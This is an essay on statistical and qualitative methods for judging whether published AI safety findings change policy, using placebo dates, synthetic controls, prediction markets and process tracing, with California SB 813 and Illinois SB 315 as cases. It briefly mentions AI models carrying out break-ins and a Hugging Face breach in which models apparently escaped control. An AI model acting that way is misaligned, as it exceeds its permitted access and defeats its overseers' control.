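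1. Choose a statistic, such as the change in the number of House members who mention AI risk between the four weeks before a date and the four weeks after it.
2. Calculate it for the date of the finding.
3. Calculate it for N placebo dates.
4. Count the placebo dates with a change at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by N + 1. This is the p-value.

With 19 placebo dates, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, which occurs when the change at the real date is larger than the change at every placebo date. With five placebo dates the minimum is 1/6, so even a very large effect could not reach the usual 5% level. *Short-Run Multi-Outcome Effects of Nightlife Regulation in San Juan* (2025) applies the same formula to a single treated unit, and adds placebo dates when there are too few comparison areas.

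Comparing an event with 19 placebo dates requires about three years of data, because 20 eight-week windows that don't overlap take 160 weeks. The test also assumes that any of those dates could have produced a change like the real one, but interest in AI was much lower a few years ago. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) found that the share of Wall Street Journal articles about AI risk rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. A 10% increase in that share would have been 0.03 percentage points in 2016 and 0.77 percentage points in 2025. An ordinary month in 2026 can therefore look unusual when compared with placebo dates from years with less coverage. Measuring changes in percent rather than percentage points helps, as does using only recent dates, though the second option leaves fewer dates for comparison.

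It's better to pick placebo dates mechanically, for example every eighth Monday, and keep even those that had big AI news of their own. Other AI news also broke in the weeks around the July disclosures, so comparing July only with quiet months would attribute the effect of that other news to the finding.

The test has little power. For an 80% chance that the change after the finding is larger than the changes at all 19 placebo dates, the finding would have to move the outcome by about three times the standard deviation of ordinary changes.

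### Synthetic control

A synthetic control is a weighted average of untreated units, with the weights chosen so that the average follows the treated unit as closely as possible before the event. *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024) notes that many well-known applications have one treated unit and only a few controls. Usually the units are places, such as one state that passed a law and others that didn't. That won't work for a national news story, because it reaches every state. The researcher can use policy topics as the units instead.

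In an invented example, members of Congress give 14 speeches a week on AI risk before a finding, 20 on children's online safety and 10 on cryptocurrency. A synthetic control made of 40% online safety and 60% cryptocurrency matches the AI risk figure, since 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 14. After the finding, weekly speeches rise to 25 on online safety and 30 on AI risk, and stay at 10 on cryptocurrency. The synthetic control is now 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 10 = 16, so the estimated effect is 30 − 16 = 14 speeches a week. In practice, the weights have to reproduce the ups and downs of many earlier weeks, not just one average.

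To get a p-value, the researcher builds a synthetic control for each of the other topics, as if the finding had been about that topic. The San Juan study compares units by the ratio of the gap's size after the event to its size before, because a poor match beforehand usually leads to a large gap afterwards. With 19 other topics, the smallest possible p-value is again 1/20.

The method removes whatever affects all the topics together, such as a recess or an election campaign. It fails in several situations that are likely for AI:

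- **The finding affects the comparison topics.** News of an AI break-in also leads to speeches about cybersecurity. If cybersecurity is in the mixture, it rises too, and the estimate is too small. If AI takes floor time from the other topics, the estimate is too large.
- **Other events affect only AI.** A resignation at a laboratory or a chief executive's essay raises attention to AI risk and leaves cryptocurrency alone, so the method attributes its effect to the finding.
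- **No mixture is high enough.** The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the average can't exceed the highest topic in it. If AI already gets 24 speeches a week, no mixture of 20 and 10 will match it. The same happens if AI is growing faster than every other topic.

### Comparing more and less exposed groups

Even when everyone has had the chance to hear about a finding, some people hear much more about it than others. A researcher could compare legislators from areas where the main newspaper put the story on its front page with legislators from areas where it didn't. The regression is

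Yᵢₜ = aᵢ + gₜ + b·Eᵢ·afterₜ + error,

where Eᵢ is the exposure of group i, afterₜ is 1 from the date of the finding on, and b is the additional change among more exposed groups. The design assumes that without the finding, the more and less exposed groups would have changed by the same amount.

That assumption is doubtful here because editors put AI stories on the front page where readers already follow AI, and those readers probably react more to other AI stories. The researcher can check whether the same areas moved more after earlier AI news unrelated to the finding.

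Estimating the finding's whole effect from b requires another assumption, because gₜ absorbs any effect shared by all areas. Suppose concern rises by 9 points in highly exposed areas and by 6 in the others, so b is 3. If the less exposed areas ignored the finding, its effect was 3 points in the highly exposed areas and zero elsewhere, with 6 points of background change. But the data would be the same if the less exposed areas heard half as much and so reacted half as strongly, in which case the effect was 6 points in the highly exposed areas and 3 in the others, with 3 points of background change.

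A small number of exposed areas also limits precision, even if many people live in them. If only three states had heavy coverage, the researcher has the same problem as in the simulations by Alvarez and colleagues, where false alarms occurred 22% of the time with three treated units.

### Pooling many findings

Studying more findings makes it possible to detect smaller effects. If ordinary changes in an outcome have a standard deviation of s, the average change after k unrelated findings has a standard error of s/√k. A researcher with 16 findings could reliably detect an average effect of about 0.7s, compared with about 3s for a single finding tested against 19 placebo dates.

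Findings published close together don't count separately. With two-week windows, OpenAI's and Anthropic's July disclosures are effectively one event. A handful of findings may also be too few for any test to reach the 5% level. If an outcome is equally likely to rise or fall by chance, it will rise after four findings out of four 1/16 of the time, which is above 5%, and after five out of five 1/32 of the time. *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small* (2018) reports that one test of this kind also needs at least five treated and five untreated groups to have any chance of reaching the 5% level.

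Researchers have to choose the findings by a rule they set before they know what followed, or the sample will favour famous findings. For example, the rule could be to include every evaluation report that the five largest American AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute publish in 2027 and 2028.

Preregistration means publishing the rule, the outcome, the time window and the test before seeing the data. Without it, even an honest researcher with three outcomes, four window lengths and two lists of search terms can run 24 analyses. If they were independent and no finding had any effect, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. The usual correction is to require a p-value of at most 0.05/24, or about 0.002. A placebo-date test needs at least 479 placebo dates to reach that, which would take more than nine years at one a week. Naming one main outcome in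 advance requires far less data.

Preregistration is less useful for findings that are already public. People who follow AI policy know that officials wrote letters within two weeks of OpenAI's admission, so a researcher who now registers "official letters within 14 days" as her outcome already knows part of the answer.

Pooling estimates the average effect of findings, and most findings probably have no effect. Suppose one finding in 50 moves the outcome by 5s and the rest don't move it. The average effect is then 0.1s, and detecting it takes at least 780 findings. Counting large jumps works better. If ordinary changes follow a normal distribution, about 0.3% of them would exceed 3s in either direction, so two or more such jumps after 100 findings would happen by chance about 3% of the time. Political attention tends to have more extreme weeks than a normal distribution predicts, so the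 researcher should use placebo dates to estimate how often large jumps happen by chance.

### Market prices

Most policy outcomes change slowly, which leaves time for other events to affect them, but market prices can react within minutes. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if something happens, such as a bill becoming law by the end of the year. A price of 12 cents means traders put the chance at roughly 12%. If a laboratory publishes a finding at 10 a.m. and the price rises from 12 to 15 cents by noon, the finding probably raised traders' estimate by about 3 percentage points, unless other news came out that morning.

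Market price changes over a two-hour window can separate the effects of events that are too close together for polls to distinguish, such as the disclosures of 21 and 30 July. Each year also has about 250 trading days to use as placebo dates. Because the price already reflects whatever traders expected, the change measures only what was new in the finding.

Nobody seems to have measured the effect of an AI safety finding this way, and it would be difficult. A contract on the bill has to exist before the finding comes out, which rules out bills that legislators write in response to it. Most bills also have little chance of passing. A finding that raises the chance from 2% to 2.5% makes the law a quarter more likely but moves the price by only half a cent, which is less than the gap between buying and selling prices in many small markets. The price of one bill could also fall because the finding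 made a stricter bill more likely. Finally, the price reflects only what traders believe about Congress.

The closest published work studies share prices. Shen sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 into categories of AI risk, measured how strongly each company's share price moved with unexpected news in each category, and tested whether the most sensitive shares earned higher returns. Only the misinformation category gave a consistent result. After adjustment for standard risk factors, shares that rose most with unexpected misinformation news earned about 0.5% a month more than those that rose least.

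The peaks in that category came mainly from policy news, such as the EU AI Act and American executive orders, so Shen suggests that it measures how clear the rules on AI are becoming. The category for AI system failures, the closest one to safety findings, didn't yield a usable measure. The study tests whether investors earn a premium over ten years, so it can't show whether any particular finding changed a law's prospects.

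Share prices would be a poor measure of a single finding's effect on policy. If a strict AI law would cut a company's value by 5%, and a finding makes the law 3 percentage points more likely, the share price should fall by 0.15%. If the price typically moves by 2% a day, detecting a drop that small takes about 1,400 findings. The price might also fall for other reasons, such as the lawsuits a company may face after disclosing a break-in.

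### Process tracing

Statistical designs need many cases, but process tracing can be used on one. The researcher looks for the documents and steps that should exist if a causal claim is true. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished several kinds of evidence by how much they can prove. Failing a hoop test rules a claim out, but passing it proves little. For example, if a finding caused an amendment, the sponsor's office must have known about the finding before it wrote the amendment. A smoking gun is evidence that would be very unlikely unless the claim were true, such as a dated email asking for a clause because of the finding. Most true claims leave no smoking gun, so its absence is only weak evidence against a claim.

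Bayes' rule makes the difference exact. The odds that the claim is true, after seeing a piece of evidence, are the odds before multiplied by

P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if it is false).

The table starts from a 50% belief that the finding caused the amendment, and uses invented but plausible probabilities.

| Evidence | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief if found | Belief if absent |
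|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sponsor knew of the finding beforehand (hoop test) | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| An email requests the clause because of the finding (smoking gun) | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

Researchers can multiply the likelihood ratios for several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent. Five news articles that quote the same aide count as one piece of evidence. Politicians' statements also need care, because a senator may claim credit for an idea that came from a company's report.

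### Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 fails the most basic hoop test, that a cause must come before its effect. Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, ten days before Hugging Face disclosed its breach. The Illinois legislature had passed the bill by late May, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis that California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for a hearing on 1 July. A study that counted state laws by month would still place SB 315 in July, along with the disclosures.

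Earlier findings could still have influenced the bill. Anthropic's April announcement about the hacking ability of its Mythos model came before the bill passed, but a researcher would need the drafts to see whether the announcement changed the text.

SB 315 also helps in estimating what later policy would have looked like without the summer's events. It requires large-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire outside auditors every year and publish summaries of the results. The White House accord of September included an external auditor too, but Illinois had already made audits compulsory, and Anthropic and a draft bill in Congress had proposed outside evaluation in June. The accord's auditor clause is therefore much weaker evidence that the summer's events influenced policy than its clause against hacking.

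### California

California's SB 813 is a harder case, because Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September, eight weeks after the breach became public. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) gives the dates on which the legislature changed the bill, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) has the text of each version:

| Date | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | Make occupational therapists keep patient records for longer |
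| 26 March 2025 | Give developers a defence against lawsuits if a private body had certified their AI |
| 5 January 2026 | Create a state commission to designate "independent verification organizations", which assess AI systems |
| 2 July 2026 | Have the commission write two tiers of safety standards for auditors to apply |
| 24 August 2026 | Drop the commission and the two tiers, and have a state agency set criteria for the organizations |
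| 26 August 2026 | Narrow the definition of an audit to a company's internal controls (the version that became law) |

The disclosure can't have been the reason for the bill, which had been about AI for 16 months and had passed the Senate by 31 votes to 7 in January. Whether the disclosure changed the bill's content needs a separate test. If legislators had rewritten the bill in alarm, the August text should be stricter than the July text, or at least deal more with models that escape control.

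The August text is weaker. It states that no developer has to hire a verification organization or undergo an audit, which the July version did not spell out. The March 2025 version named "model autonomy and exfiltration" among the risks certifiers should address, which is close to what happened at Hugging Face, but the signed law doesn't mention that risk. The rewrite also has ordinary explanations. The California Chamber of Commerce objected in July that seven commissioners couldn't have the expertise to set standards for every industry, and the Assembly's appropriations committee expected the commission's work to cost tens of millions of dollars.

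One change does fit the disclosure. The 24 August rewrite added "lapses in cybersecurity" to the reasons for suspending a verification organization. The phrase wasn't in the July version, so the claim passes that hoop test. But the phrase concerns the auditors' security, not that of the AI models, and someone drafting rules for firms with access to powerful models might have added it without the disclosure. I count it as slight evidence for the claim.

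The legislature's explanations changed very little. The Assembly's analyses of 24 and 26 August repeat much of the background from the July analysis almost word for word, and neither mentions the breach. When Newsom signed the bill, its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, said it carried out a recommendation of the governor's expert panel on AI and that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to act, according to his office. A politician who had acted because of a famous hack would have had good reason to mention it, so its absence from these public explanations is more informative than the lack of a private email would be.

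The votes are the most suggestive evidence. Seven senators voted against the bill in January, before the disclosure, and none did on 30 August, after it, so the votes resemble a small panel survey of legislators. But the August version had no commission and no requirement on developers, so the opponents may have changed their votes because the bill had changed.

The list of supporters also changed. Anthropic wasn't on it in July but was by the end of August, a month after it published the review of its own models' break-ins. But it had already called for independent evaluation in June, and the letter quoted in the Senate's analysis doesn't mention any break-in. Interviews with McNerney's staff and with Fathom, the group that sponsored the bill, could settle more than further reading of the text, because they could show who asked for the August changes and when.

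Researchers should also check a law's text instead of relying on summaries. In mid-September, GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) still described the law as creating the commission, even though the signed text copied below that description doesn't create one.

### Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19

With few AI cases available, several writers have turned to earlier technologies. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI geopolitics, compared four events to see which ones led to international agreements:

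- **Three Mile Island (1979).** A partial meltdown at an American reactor led to stricter American rules but no treaty.
- **Chernobyl (1986).** Countries agreed on two binding conventions, on early notification and assistance, within five months.
- **The ozone hole (1985).** The discovery of severe ozone loss over Antarctica preceded the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals responsible.
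- **COVID-19.** The World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025, but negotiating it took more than three years, the US didn't take part, and the organization can't enforce it.

According to the comparison, such events lead to agreements when five conditions hold: an institution with the expertise to draft a treaty already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, countries' interests align, and a solution is available. After Chernobyl, the International Atomic Energy Agency could bring both sides of the Cold War together. By the time of the Montreal Protocol, the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes for the chemicals it restricted.

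Five conditions that may each be present or absent can combine in 32 ways, so four events can't show which conditions matter. Some of the newsletter's own evidence also counts against particular conditions. The 2011 Fukushima disaster had the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, and the atomic energy agency already existed, but the disaster led only to a non-binding plan. The newsletter calls its conditions a rough map, not a predictive model.

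The ozone case is the most relevant to AI safety findings because it is the only one of the four that was a published result. The others were accidents or epidemics. Two scientists warned in 1974 that common chemicals could destroy ozone, and industry held off regulation for ten years. The 1985 result had consequences much sooner. The difference suggests that a finding's effect depends heavily on what is already in place when it appears, although the 1985 result also measured damage that had already happened, while the 1974 warning was a prediction.

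The dates need the same checks as in Illinois. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists 12 events that activists used to argue for regulating a technology. It gives the Vienna Convention of 1985 and the Montreal Protocol as results of the ozone hole's discovery. But countries adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, before *Nature* published the discovery in May.

The list also shows that events can outnumber outcomes, since four of its events add only two outcomes. Two medical scandals that became public in 1971 and 1972 are both listed as causes of the 1974 American law on research ethics. Mad cow disease and Dolly the cloned sheep are both listed as causes of the European moratorium on genetically modified crops.

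Ten of the 12 events on the list preceded at least some change in policy or practice. This doesn't show that warnings usually work, because people are more likely to remember and write about warnings that were followed by change. Suppose 200 comparable events happened and 20 of them led to new rules. If historians later discuss 80% of those 20 and only 5% of the other 180, they will discuss 16 events that led to new rules and 9 that didn't. Among the events they discuss, 64% led to new rules, compared with 10% of all 200.

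The Option Space partly avoided this by including events with different outcomes, but it still used well-documented cases that people in AI governance often cite. A better sample would consist of events chosen by their characteristics, as Birkland proposed, and might include every nuclear accident above a certain severity rating. Only two accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, have received the severity scale's top rating, and only one of them led to a treaty.

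The period a study covers matters as much as its sample. By 1985, Three Mile Island had produced no international agreement, but the American nuclear industry had responded by founding an institute whose members inspected one another's plants. After Chernobyl, reactor operators around the world copied that model. A study that ended in 1985 would have missed this spread, as would a study that looked only at treaties, however long it ran.
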